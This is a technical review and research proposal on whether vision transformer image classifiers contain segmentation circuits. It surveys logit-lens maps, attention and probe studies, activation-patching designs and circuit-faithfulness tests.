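The missing experiment would not be difficult, because *ForAug* already provides photographs, object masks and inpainted backgrounds. A researcher could fill the same masks with grey, blur, scenery and another animal, then score every component of one vision transformer under each fill. The researcher should also measure how much the scores vary under a single fill, because even repeated searches with the same corruption disagree. A rank correlation of 0.7 between grey and inpainted fills would be little evidence that the fill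 matters if two random halves of the photographs, both inpainted, also correlated at 0.7. If the two halves correlated at 0.95, the fill would account for much of the difference between the grey and inpainted rankings.

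## What is known about segmentation inside image classifiers

A vision transformer trained on ImageNet gets one label per photograph and no training reward for marking where the object is. Even so, applying the model's class head to every image patch produces a rough segmentation map. The class head is the final weight matrix, which the model normally applies only to the class token. Joseph demonstrated this segmentation with Prisma and describes it as an emergent property.

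Such a map could support three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Readout: an outsider can recover the map from the model's activations.
- Production: identifiable components compute which image patches belong together.
- Use: the model's choice of class depends on that grouping.

Showing that a model has a segmentation circuit requires evidence that the circuit produces the segmentation. If the circuit is meant to explain how the model classifies images, there must also be evidence that the model uses the segmentation to classify them. Being able to decode a segmentation from the model's activations doesn't establish either. In the counting models, for example, counts could be decoded but had no effect on the models' answers.

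### Reading a class from every image patch

Joseph's readout is a logit lens, a technique from language research that sends an internal state straight to the model's output step. It needs no further training. The researcher runs the photograph through the model, stores the final state hᵢ of each image patch's token, and treats that token as if it were the class token:

scores for image patch i = W · hᵢ + b

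W and b are the weights of the class head. Each image patch gets the highest-scoring label, which Joseph draws as an emoji.

In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the image patches on the cat were labelled as cat and those on the toilet as toilet. But in other pictures, the centre of a green apple was labelled as a bagel, and a group of children as "abaya", a kind of robe. Joseph suspects an ethnic bias in the "abaya" label and attributes it partly to ImageNet's limited set of classes.

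Labeling part of the apple as a bagel is the more useful mistake for judging whether the model segments objects. If the model first grouped the apple's image patches and then named the group, it would give the whole apple one label, right or wrong. Mixed labels within one apple seem more likely to come from labeling patches separately by their local appearance.

Joseph also applied the class head to earlier states, which amounts to deleting the layers in between. Just before block 9, this method detected an animal but labelled the cat a dog. "Cat" first appeared just before block 10 of twelve.

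These earlier readings may be misleading. When a reader commented on how poor they were, Joseph replied that different layers may use different directions for the same information. Suppose block 5 stores "cat" along one direction and block 9 moves it to another. The class head responds only to the second direction, so it would miss the information at block 5. The change at block 10 shows when the class head can detect "cat", but the model may have recognised the animal earlier. Joseph suggests checking this with a tuned lens, which trains a separate probe for each block.

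The final layer has a milder version of the same problem, because the class head was trained only on class tokens. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's activations into thousands of features and found that in deeper layers the class token used more of them while the image patches used fewer. The two kinds of token therefore differ statistically, at least in CLIP. Joseph also supports the map with a handful of pictures and does not score it against human outlines.

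The readout may work because a transformer applies the same attention and MLP weights to every token, so the operations that write evidence for "cat" into the class token can also write it into image patches. An image patch full of fur that attends mainly to itself and its neighbours could then end up labelled "cat" without any component grouping the patches that belong together. This conjecture would explain both the cat and the bagel.

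The final map comes too late to influence the answer, as do the late object tokens in the counting models. If the classifier uses a segmentation map, it must use one from an earlier layer. Joseph's result therefore supports only the claim that a segmentation map can be read out of the classifier.

### Attention maps and register tokens

The best-known attention maps that show object boundaries come from DINO, a method that Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021. DINO trains a vision transformer without labels by having a student network match a teacher network's output on altered views of the same photograph. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, describes these visible boundaries as a known property of DINO and its successors.

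Attention weights, unlike Joseph's labels, are part of the model's own computation. But they only show where a head reads from, and a head that attends to a whole zebra could be collecting its colour, its texture or its class. DINO also isn't an image classifier, because it is trained without class labels. Its maps are evidence that segmentation can be read out of a self-supervised network, but they don't show whether the same is true of a supervised one.

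The object outlines in attention maps aren't always clean. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) shows a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box. Every head of the unmodified DINOv2, a later version of DINO, attended at least partly to the box, which made the segmentation ambiguous. With additional training objectives, some heads attended mainly to individual doughnuts and another to the box.

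Attention maps are also untidy because some background tokens store information about the whole image. When a head reads one of these tokens, its map shows a bright spot on an empty part of the image, such as a patch of sky. Register tokens are extra blank tokens where the model can store this information instead, and according to Joseph they improved attention maps dramatically.

Registers might also change the patch-level readout. If a sky token holds a summary of a cat photograph, the class head may label that piece of sky "cat". Moving the summary to a register would remove the error without making the model any better at grouping. Joseph lists the effect of registers on the segmentation map as an open problem.

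### Splitting CLIP's output by position

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, obtained a map from what each image patch adds to the model's output. Because each attention head adds a weighted sum over image patches to the class token, the researchers could split the total by position:

contribution of image patch i = Σ (attention from class token to i) × (what the head copies from i), summed over layers and heads

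CLIP represents images and text in the same space. The researchers could therefore measure how far each contribution points towards a description such as "An image of a zebra". They subtracted the average map for all ImageNet classes, applied a threshold, and compared the result with human outlines on 4,276 photographs:

| Method | Pixels correct | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.7% | 43.8% |
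| Grad-CAM | 70.3% | 44.5% |
| Transformer Attribution | 69.2% | 47.5% |
| Contribution by position | 75.2% | 54.5% |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by their combined area. The new method's overlap of 54.5% is still rough, but it beat raw attention by almost 11 points, presumably because it accounts for what each head copies as well as where it reads.

In a test of which layers matter, replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages (mean ablation) lowered ImageNet accuracy by one to three points across three model sizes. Doing the same to the attention layers had little effect until it reached the last four. These results cover only direct contributions. An ablated component's normal output still reached the later layers, so an early head that groups image patches would look unimportant even if the late heads depended on it.

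This study comes closer than Joseph's to showing use. The contributions add up to the representation that CLIP classifies with, so the localised evidence affects the answer. But the researcher names the class in advance, and the evidence doesn't require grouping, since the map would look the same if each image patch of a zebra separately supplied evidence for "zebra". Production has partial support because the last attention layers deliver the evidence, but the study doesn't identify the components that gave each patch its content.

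In one experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues changed how CLIP separates objects from scenery. They used pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land, and mean-ablated the heads that seemed to specialise in locations. In a large model, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five attempts at ablating ten random heads. Some of CLIP's background evidence therefore passes through separate heads, which can be ablated while the model still recognises the bird. The effect was much smaller in the largest model (37.2% to 43.3%), and specialisation among heads does not show that CLIP divides the image into objects.

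*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extended this kind of segmentation to a version of CLIP that uses a convolutional network. Its method outperformed earlier ones on that model, so such segmentation doesn't require a vision transformer.

### A probe for "same object"

None of these maps directly tests whether the model represents two image patches as parts of one object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to do this. It takes the states x and y of two image patches and computes

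probability of same object = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe learns W and b from photographs with human outlines. The important feature is that it multiplies x by y. Suppose one number in each state is +1 on the left zebra and −1 on the right one. The product is +1 for two image patches on the same zebra and −1 otherwise, whereas no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate these cases. In DINOv2-Large, the multiplying probe did better than a linear one from the middle layers on. It also did better than a probe that first assigned each image patch to a class and then compared the classes.

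Most pairs of image patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time:

| Model | Best accuracy | Gain | Position of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 78% of the way through |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 | 65% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 | 13% |

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. The supervised model matters most here because it is an ordinary image classifier. Its probe made about two-fifths fewer errors than always answering "different" would, which is good evidence for readout.

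In a test picture with identical red cars, DINOv2-Large separated the cars in its middle layers and increasingly merged them in later layers. A map from the last layer may therefore show classes rather than individual objects, even if the model distinguished the objects earlier.

Li and colleagues then intervened at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They treated the part of each state that the probe uses as its "binding" part, shuffled these parts among the image patches, and retrained simple segmentation heads on the result:

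| Share shuffled | Class segmentation | Object segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

The segmentation columns show average overlap. Shuffling hurt the separation of individual objects more than the labelling of classes, as one would expect if the shuffled part encodes which object an image patch belongs to. Giving every image patch its object's average binding part instead raised object segmentation to 37.0%, but this gain is weaker evidence because the averages were computed using the true outlines.

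Shuffling almost any informative part of the states would harm segmentation, so the results need a matched control that shuffles an arbitrary part of the same size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between binding and other features, and that they haven't established a causal link with performance on later tasks. The intervention gives some evidence that DINOv2's training objective benefits from the binding information, but they didn't measure whether classification uses it. The intervention also changes a set of directions in the residual stream without identifying the heads or MLPs that produce them.

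A high score on this probe may also owe a lot to distance. Singal, who reused the probe, found that its accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects covering two to four image patches to 61.6% for those covering at least 64. The cause was mostly the distance d between the two image patches, and the probability that the probe linked them followed

probability = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO collection, λ was about 5.5 image patches and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore falls to 37% of its initial value after 5.5 patches and to about 14% after 11. The probe linked two parts of the same object less than half the time when they were more than fifteen patches apart.

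The probe also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 points more often than two of different classes. Singal concludes that the signal combines local coherence with a weaker tendency to group by class. The study didn't include a supervised classifier or a causal test, but its results weaken the case that 84% or 90% accuracy reflects a full segmentation map.

### Heads that follow an outline

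In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for components that might produce the signal. They trained the same kind of probe on pictures of two identical coloured blobs placed close together, so the probe could not use colour or shape to tell them apart. They then rotated the image patches or shuffled their positions within a blob, which broke up the outline. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the probe's best accuracy was 95.5% with intact blobs and 84.7% with scrambled ones. Continuous outlines therefore help, but the model clearly has other cues.

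To find the heads involved, they measured attention from the neighbouring image patches on the outline to one target image patch:

continuity score = attention when the outline continues / attention when the target is rotated

A score of 8 means the head attends eight times as strongly when the outline is unbroken. High-scoring heads were mostly in the first four layers, and in the supervised models mainly in layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0). The scores on blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects had an average correlation of 0.66, so the preference isn't limited to artificial shapes.

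The researchers then mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads before each probed layer. They compared how much probe accuracy fell on intact and scrambled blobs, and repeated the test with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating the continuity heads was typically more selective for intact blobs than ablating the random sets in at least one layer of each model.

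An effect in one layer per model is weak evidence. Tartaglini and Lepori plot the middle half of the random results, so a random set would land above the plotted range a quarter of the time. With ten independent layers, this would happen in at least one layer 94% of the time. The layers aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but some of the apparent effect could be chance. However, the random sets may have included continuity heads outside the top five, which would hide a real difference. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but "somewhat preliminary".

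Of these studies that include ordinary image classifiers, this one gives the most direct evidence that models produce segmentation information. It examines one cue, the continuity of an outline, and measures the accuracy of a probe. No one has tested whether ablating these heads changes the predicted class.

### Telling two zebras apart

A map that labels every striped image patch "zebra" can't show where one zebra ends and the next begins. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) tests for this distinction by comparing pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two objects of the same category. The two kinds of pair are matched for the distance and direction between patches, so neither proximity nor category can reveal whether a pair lies on one object or two. Before this matching, proximity alone scored 0.79 on COCO, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

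The researchers trained no probe. They measured how similar two tokens were in the residual stream, and how strongly they attended to each other in a head chosen on separate photographs. The results on COCO include five of the eight models:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention in chosen head |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.565 | 0.730 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.765 |
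| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.746 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.625 |

The supervised classifier had the second-weakest attention score of the eight models, ahead of only the original DINO, and none of its heads stood out. This is a reason not to assume that a classifier has the same specialised heads as DINOv2, though it could still have a segmentation circuit spread across many heads.

Registers made almost no difference to these attention scores. The comparison excludes attention to the registers themselves, and it is between two separately trained models, with different heads chosen in each. Still, a model can evidently have cleaner attention maps without separating objects better.

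MAE's high score is surprising because it did poorly with Li and colleagues' probe. Singal also found almost no same-object signal in MAE, but Tartaglini and Lepori's probe reached 99.0% on it with blobs. Photographs are harder than blobs, and information may be easier to find inside particular heads than in the residual stream. A poor probe result in the residual stream is therefore weak evidence that a model can't group image patches.

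*Objects as Addresses* examines head 2 in layer 10 of DINOv2 (counting layers from 1). Image patches on the same object tended to attend to the same region, even when they looked different. In matching two body parts to the same person, the average location of this attention separated individuals with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for residual-stream similarity. Identical zebras pasted into an image had different attention locations, and when one copy was moved, its attention location moved too.

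Part of each token's query, the vector that determines where the token reads, specifies this region. It gives every row r and column c a score:

score(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

The query sets the five coefficients. For example, along a single row, 4c − c² is highest at column 2 and 10c − c² at column 5, so changing a coefficient moves the region the head reads. Grouping image patches by these coefficients matched the true objects with a score of 0.615, compared with 0.289 for grouping by DINOv2's final features, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The score covers only patches that belong to objects. The background stayed fragmented and the boundaries were imperfect.

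The causal test replaced the coefficients in the query of an image patch on person A with those from a patch on person B. Across 215 scenes, the head's attention shifted from A towards B, while random changes of the same size left it mostly on A. The same edit reversed the chosen head's preference in six of the seven other base-sized models.

But later heads that distinguish individuals still preferred person A. The edit therefore controls where one head reads but doesn't change which person the rest of the network associates with the image patch. The study strongly supports readout and shows how one component directs its attention. It doesn't show that this head produces a grouping that later layers depend on, and it doesn't test classification.

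### Which comes first, the class or the grouping

None of these experiments removes the grouping from an image classifier and then measures whether it still classifies the object correctly. The order in which information appears weakly suggests that classifiers group first and classify afterwards. In Li and colleagues' supervised model, the same-object probe peaked 39% of the way through the network, and Tartaglini and Lepori found continuity heads near the start of theirs. In Joseph's example, the cat became readable only in the last few blocks. However, these results come from different models, and the logit lens may detect classes later than they form.

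*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests the opposite. It ranked attention heads by their importance for naming objects and for locating them, then set groups of heads to zero. Removing unimportant heads caused only a slight decline in performance. The two sets of important heads overlapped little, yet removing the naming heads also made the models much worse at locating objects. The paper concludes that the models first identify an object and then work out its extent. This order may not hold in ImageNet classifiers, which, unlike these models, never have to answer questions about where things are. If it does, the map in Joseph's cat photograph would be a by-product of recognising the cat.

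## Tests that could confirm a segmentation circuit

A segmentation circuit could have produced Joseph's map of the cat, or the map could be a by-product of recognition. Telling these apart requires images for which the two mechanisms would produce different maps, and a hypothesis precise enough to be proved wrong. The experiments below without a source are unpublished proposals.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

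The hypothesis is that a trained image classifier contains a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that passes information between image patches depending on whether the patches belong to the same object. If a researcher disabled this set, the model would no longer reliably give the patches of one zebra the same label, although it could still recognise stripes.

Simpler processes could also produce a map:

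- Separate recognition: the model labels each image patch from its own pixels, so fur becomes "cat" wherever it appears.
- Smoothing: each token mixes with its neighbours, regardless of where the object ends.
- Readout: the model holds no map, and the researcher's probe computes one from colours, positions and other stored details.

Smoothing and the hypothesis can share one formula:

new state of token i = Σ wᵢⱼ × (state of token j), summed over all tokens j

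Under smoothing, the weight wᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between image patches i and j. Under the segmentation hypothesis, it also depends on whether they belong to the same object, so a patch just across the object's boundary counts for less than an equally distant patch inside the object.

Smoothing alone can produce a clean segmentation map, so the map doesn't confirm a segmentation circuit. Suppose a row of image patches carries zebra evidence of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and smoothing gives each token half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The two values at the boundary become 0.75 and 0.25. If the researcher labels everything above 0.5 as zebra, the boundary is exactly right, even though no component detected it.

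### Scoring the map

The usual measure for a segmentation map is intersection over union, which is the overlap score that earlier studies used:

intersection over union = image patches in both regions / image patches in either region

Suppose a map marks 12 image patches as zebra, the zebra covers 10, and 8 are in both regions. Together the regions cover 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 patches, so the intersection over union is 8/14, or 0.57. Scoring the map by its percentage of correct labels would be far too generous. In a grid of 196 patches, only 6 labels are wrong, so 97% are correct. A map with no zebra at all would still get 95% of the labels right, but its intersection over union would be 0.

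The researcher also needs the objects' true outlines. Joseph points to labels by Rob Graham, who used the segmentation model SAM to mark every object in ImageNet photographs. These labels contain SAM's errors, so it would be sensible to check a sample by hand and leave out image patches that straddle an outline.

Class accuracy is the wrong measure for a segmentation circuit. Żukowska and colleagues scored their circuits by it, which suits circuits for recognising a class. But a model may recognise a zebra from a few stripes without computing where the animal ends, so disabling the segmentation circuit could leave accuracy unchanged. Conversely, overwriting the class token after the last attention block can ruin the classification without altering the segmentation map, because the map is computed from the other tokens.

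Intersection over union can also fail to detect errors, because a map that merges two neighbouring zebras can still score 1. Photographs with several animals therefore need a separate score for each animal, and a direct test of grouping needs image pairs designed for it.

### Pairs that change only the grouping

A grouping pair keeps an ambiguous image patch identical in both images but attaches it to a different object in each. For example, a length of grey hose could lie between a vacuum cleaner and a petrol pump, both of which are ImageNet classes. In a grid 14 image patches wide, one row would look like this:

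| Columns | 1–3 | 4 | 5–9 | 10 | 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | vacuum cleaner | hose | hose | floor | petrol pump |
| Image B | vacuum cleaner | floor | hose | hose | petrol pump |

The hose belongs to the vacuum cleaner in image A and to the pump in image B. Column 7 shows the same pixels in both, and so do the two columns on either side of it. It is also equally far from the two machines. The researcher applies the class head to the token at column 7 and computes

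d = logit for "vacuum cleaner" − logit for "petrol pump"

grouping effect = d in image A − d in image B

Repeating the test with the machines swapped and averaging the results cancels any bias toward the left or right side. The scene is equally unusual in both images.

Separate recognition predicts a grouping effect of 0, because the pixels at column 7 don't change. Smoothing by distance also predicts 0 after averaging. A segmentation circuit predicts a positive effect. The class head can't create this effect, since it processes one token at a time and the token at column 7 started out the same in both runs. Any difference must have reached column 7 through attention.

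Smoothing could still look like grouping if tokens mix mainly with others from similar-looking patches. Information about the vacuum cleaner could then enter the hose at column 4 and spread along its grey patches. Painting the hose in alternating colours, the same way in both images, would weaken this route because adjacent patches would no longer look alike. If the grouping effect remained, that would be better evidence that the model groups patches by object.

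### Patching the candidate heads

With image A as the clean image and image B as the corrupted one, the researcher can restore the candidate heads' outputs at the hose tokens. Suppose d is 1.2 for image A and −0.8 for image B, and restoring five heads raises it from −0.8 to 0.8. The recovery is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. The explanations predict different outcomes:

| Explanation | Difference at column 7 | Restoring the candidate heads |
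|---|---|---|
| Segmentation circuit | follows the object that the hose joins | high recovery, and much lower for random heads |
| Separate recognition | none | nothing to restore |
| Smoothing by distance | none after averaging | nothing to restore |
| Readout | appears with a flexible probe but not with the class head | no more effect on the probe than random heads have |

Even when recovery is high, the heads may only be passing on a grouping computed earlier. To check this, the researcher could transfer only a head's attention weights from image A and keep its value vectors from image B. If d rises, where the head attends affects the label. If d doesn't rise, the grouping information was probably already in the tokens the head attended to, and the search should move to earlier layers.

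Some heads' outputs will differ between the images just because those heads respond to the end of a hose. A control pair of images could have the same gap in two positions along a loose hose that touches neither machine. Heads whose outputs change as much between the control images may supply information about gaps, but that doesn't make them part of the grouping.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) used flexible, non-linear maps to match the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations. It measured interchange intervention accuracy, which is how well the network's response to swapped activations agrees with the algorithm's. The maps achieved over 80% accuracy even in untrained, randomly initialised models. A researcher who replaces the class head with a trained probe should therefore repeat the test on an untrained network of the same design.

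### Why deleting the object is not enough

Żukowska and colleagues' inpainted images can't separate recognition from grouping, however many of them a researcher uses. Let R be 1 if the model recognises the stripes and S be 1 if it groups the zebra's image patches, and suppose that the map is correct only when both are 1:

map = R × S

For the clean image, the map is R × S = 1 × 1 = 1. Deleting the zebra sets both R and S to 0. Restoring R alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, and restoring S alone gives 0 × 1 = 0. Inserting a corrupted R or S into the clean run also gives 0, so the two components have identical results in both directions. If the map depended on R + S instead, restoring either one would close half the gap, and their results would again be identical.

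Separating them takes one corruption that changes R alone and another that changes S alone:

| Corruption | Recognition changes | Grouping changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | yes | yes |
| Blur | yes | partly |
| Inpainting the object away | yes | yes |
| Different animal within the same outline | yes | no |
| Grouping pair | no | yes |

A component that matters for the grouping pair but not for the change of animal is a good candidate for grouping. An image editor would have to fit the horse exactly into the zebra's outline, because any visible grass along the edge would also change the grouping.

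Noise may also break early heads that read the damaged input directly, and most of the heads that Tartaglini and Lepori found to follow outlines are in the early layers. Blur could miss components that group by colour. Inpainting is still useful as a second check on components already found using the grouping pairs.

### One-directional attention and added registers

Two open problems in Joseph's list are directly relevant to the segmentation map. One is to make a vision transformer's attention one-directional, as in language models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

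Image patches have no natural order, so the researcher has to choose one, such as row by row from the top left. The class token normally comes first, and a mask copied from a language model would stop it from attending to any patch. Exempting it from the mask would let every later token get information about the whole picture through it. Moving the class token to the end avoids both problems.

If the model recognises each image patch separately, the mask should barely affect the map. If recognition depends on information from surrounding patches, the map should degrade most near the top left, where tokens can attend to very few others, and reversing the token order should move the damage to the bottom right. This would show that context matters, but not whether the model groups patches together or merely smooths across them.

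The mask also makes patching easier to interpret. If the two images of a grouping pair differ only in their lower rows, the tokens for the rows above must be identical in both runs at every layer. Photographs would then have the same advantage as the sentences about John and Mary.

However, the model was trained with all 38,416 connections among 196 image patches, and the mask removes 19,110 of them. To measure the damage caused by losing that many connections, regardless of which ones, a researcher could remove as many connections from each token as the mask does, but choose them at random. Training a new model with the mask in place would avoid the problem, but the results would describe that model rather than the original.

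Joseph's other experiment is to add register tokens and see how the map changes. The score could rise even if grouping doesn't improve. Suppose that, in the map with 12 predicted image patches, 10 true and 8 shared, three of the four false patches are sky and lose their zebra label once registers hold the summary of the scene. The map then marks 9 image patches, and the score rises from 8/14 (0.57) to 8/11 (0.73), although the labels on the zebra's patches haven't changed. The researcher should therefore also report the grouping effect. *Objects as Addresses* gives some reason to expect that effect to change little, since DINOv2 separated similar objects about equally well with and without registers.

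Joseph also suggests removing a few registers to see what stops working, and looking for heads that attend mainly to registers. The Prisma project offers nine very small vision transformers that would suit a first attempt. One has three layers and uses image patches 32 pixels wide, which makes it small enough for a person to inspect every attention pattern.

### Criteria for the whole circuit

A few heads with high recovery are candidates for a circuit. To claim that they form a segmentation circuit, a researcher would have to test the whole set:

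| Criterion | What the researcher should find |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | With only the circuit receiving clean activations, the map and the grouping effect stay close to the full model's |
| Completeness | Disabling part of the circuit has the same effect in the circuit alone as in the full model |
| Minimality | Removing any one edge makes the map or the grouping effect worse |
| Matched random controls | Random sets of edges of equal number do much worse |
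| Held-out images | The results hold for objects and scenes that played no part in the search |
| Agreement across corruptions | Other corruptions that change the grouping select largely the same edges |
| Effect on the class token | Disabling the circuit changes the classification, if the claim is that the model uses the map |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives similar informal definitions of completeness and minimality. A completeness test can reveal backup components that a circuit leaves out. Suppose heads a and b can each join the hose to the vacuum cleaner, and the full model's grouping effect is 2. A circuit with only head a also reaches 2, so it is faithful. If the researcher disables head a, the full model still reaches 1.8 through head b, but the circuit falls to 0, so the circuit is incomplete. A minimality test would not reveal the missing head, because head a is essential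 within the circuit.

*Position* (2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching that researchers should make explicit: that the chosen components cover all causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the metric captures the property of interest. Żukowska and colleagues add that faithfulness should be measured with a different metric from the one that guides pruning. The search could therefore use the logit difference at column 7, and the evaluation could use intersection over union on ordinary photographs.

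Matched random controls are necessary but can be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect, because their outputs were nearly constant, like the output of the head that always adds about 5 to the logit difference.

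A segmentation map could depend on a head that doesn't carry the grouping. Researchers can check for this by replacing the head's output with its output from a photograph in which the objects are arranged differently. If the map stays correct, the head doesn't carry the grouping.

The criterion for the class token applies only to a claim that the model uses the segmentation map. To test that claim, a researcher could disable the circuit's edges that write to image patches and leave its direct contributions to the class token intact. If those contributions were disabled too, a head that also sends class evidence directly to the class token would make the map look useful even if the model didn't use it. The photographs should be ones where grouping helps classification, such as one animal partly hiding another, because the stripes alone may be enough to identify a zebra in an easy photograph.

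### How known circuits do on strict tests

Even well-studied circuits in language models fail many strict tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) examined six circuits. Researchers had found four of them in trained models. The other two came from a compiler called Tracr, which writes a known program into a transformer's weights, so they had to pass for the tests to be credible.

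The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test disables the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed these were useless, and counted an edge as unnecessary if removing it had no more effect than removing part of a random path.

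| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planted circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| John and Mary | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the set. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect object identification circuit (the John and Mary task), or about 50% from the greater-than circuit (the later year task), left faithfulness nearly unchanged.

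Shi and colleagues also report results in the circuits' favor. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Disabling any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than disabling the same number of edges elsewhere in the network. A segmentation circuit with similar results would be a substantial finding, even if it failed the strictest tests.

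Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences. With too few photographs, almost any circuit would pass, so a researcher should first check that the test rejects a deliberately damaged circuit at the same sample size.

The comparison with random circuits also depends on sample size. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested, at the 5% significance level, whether the candidate beats at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass, the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100. Tartaglini and Lepori used only 20 random sets for their outline heads, which is too few for this test. A candidate that beats exactly 90% of all random sets would still win all 20 comparisons 12% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. The test needs at least 29 random sets,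 and with 29 the candidate must beat every one.

The choice of corruption also affected these tests. When Shi and colleagues ablated edges with activations from a changed sentence, disabling all of GPT-2 did less harm than disabling only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. The likely reason is that replacing everything produces a coherent run on the changed sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of two sentences. A test that disables a segmentation circuit with activations from another photograph could produce a similar mixture, so the researcher should repeat it with mean ablation.

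### Planting a segmentation circuit

Shi and colleagues had a known answer to compare with because they used compiled models, but such models differ greatly from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses models that fall between compiled and ordinarily trained ones. It trains transformers so that chosen parts follow a known algorithm and the other parts don't affect the output, then uses these models to evaluate methods of finding circuits.

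A researcher could train several small vision transformers to produce similar segmentation maps in different ways. One would contain a planted grouping circuit, another would label each image patch from its own pixels, and a third would do the same and then smooth the labels. The grouping pairs should give a positive result only for the first model. If they also give one for the smoothing model, researchers would need to redesign the pairs before applying them to an ImageNet classifier. This calibration would also show how much recovery to expect from a real circuit and how often the search includes wrong edges.

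A method that succeeds on planted circuits might still fail on ordinary classifiers, which aren't trained to keep the rest of the model from interfering with the circuit. Testing the method on a model with two planted routes, either of which can group the image patches, would show whether it can handle redundancy.

### What a stability certificate covers

Repeated searches for the same class can select noticeably different edges, as happened with Vi-CD. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works with any circuit search, for neurons or edges. The method deletes each photograph from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of runs, with a statistical margin for sampling error.

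In return, the certified components provably stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, after any r additions, deletions or replacements of photographs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. The main guarantee therefore covers a change of one photograph. Larger datasets can support values of r up to 59.

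The certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate. These results are for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on images of the class that each circuit represents:

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The gain of up to 56% is relative, a rise from 60% to 94%. The largest reduction in size, 80%, comes from a language task. Anani and colleagues suggest that certification removes components that respond to misleading cues, such as the hands and wrists that often appear with a digital watch. The images that activate the discarded neurons support this.

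The accuracy gain in the last row could also come from a bias in each circuit towards its own class. As with Vi-CD, each circuit is tested only on images of that class, so such a bias would raise its accuracy. The model gets 7% of the ImageNet-A images right and the circuits get 94%, so they disagree on at least 87% of the images, which is strange for circuits meant to preserve the model's predictions. Testing the crocodile circuit on other animals would show how much of the gain, if any, comes from bias. Intersection over union is less vulnerable to this bias. A map that labelled all 196 image patches "zebra" when the animal covers 10 would score 0.05.

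The certificate does not rule out errors caused by a flaw that all the image pairs share. If the object is missing from every corrupted photograph, the method will certify recognition components as readily as grouping components.

*CIRCUS* varies the pruning threshold and keeps only the edges that remain at every setting. The resulting circuits are 28 times smaller than the union of the circuits found across settings and retain 86% of the full graph's causal influence. *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a method for finding circuits that agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs, not just on sampled examples. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) puts confidence intervals on causal claims and states explicitly how much those claims depend on the chosen interventions.

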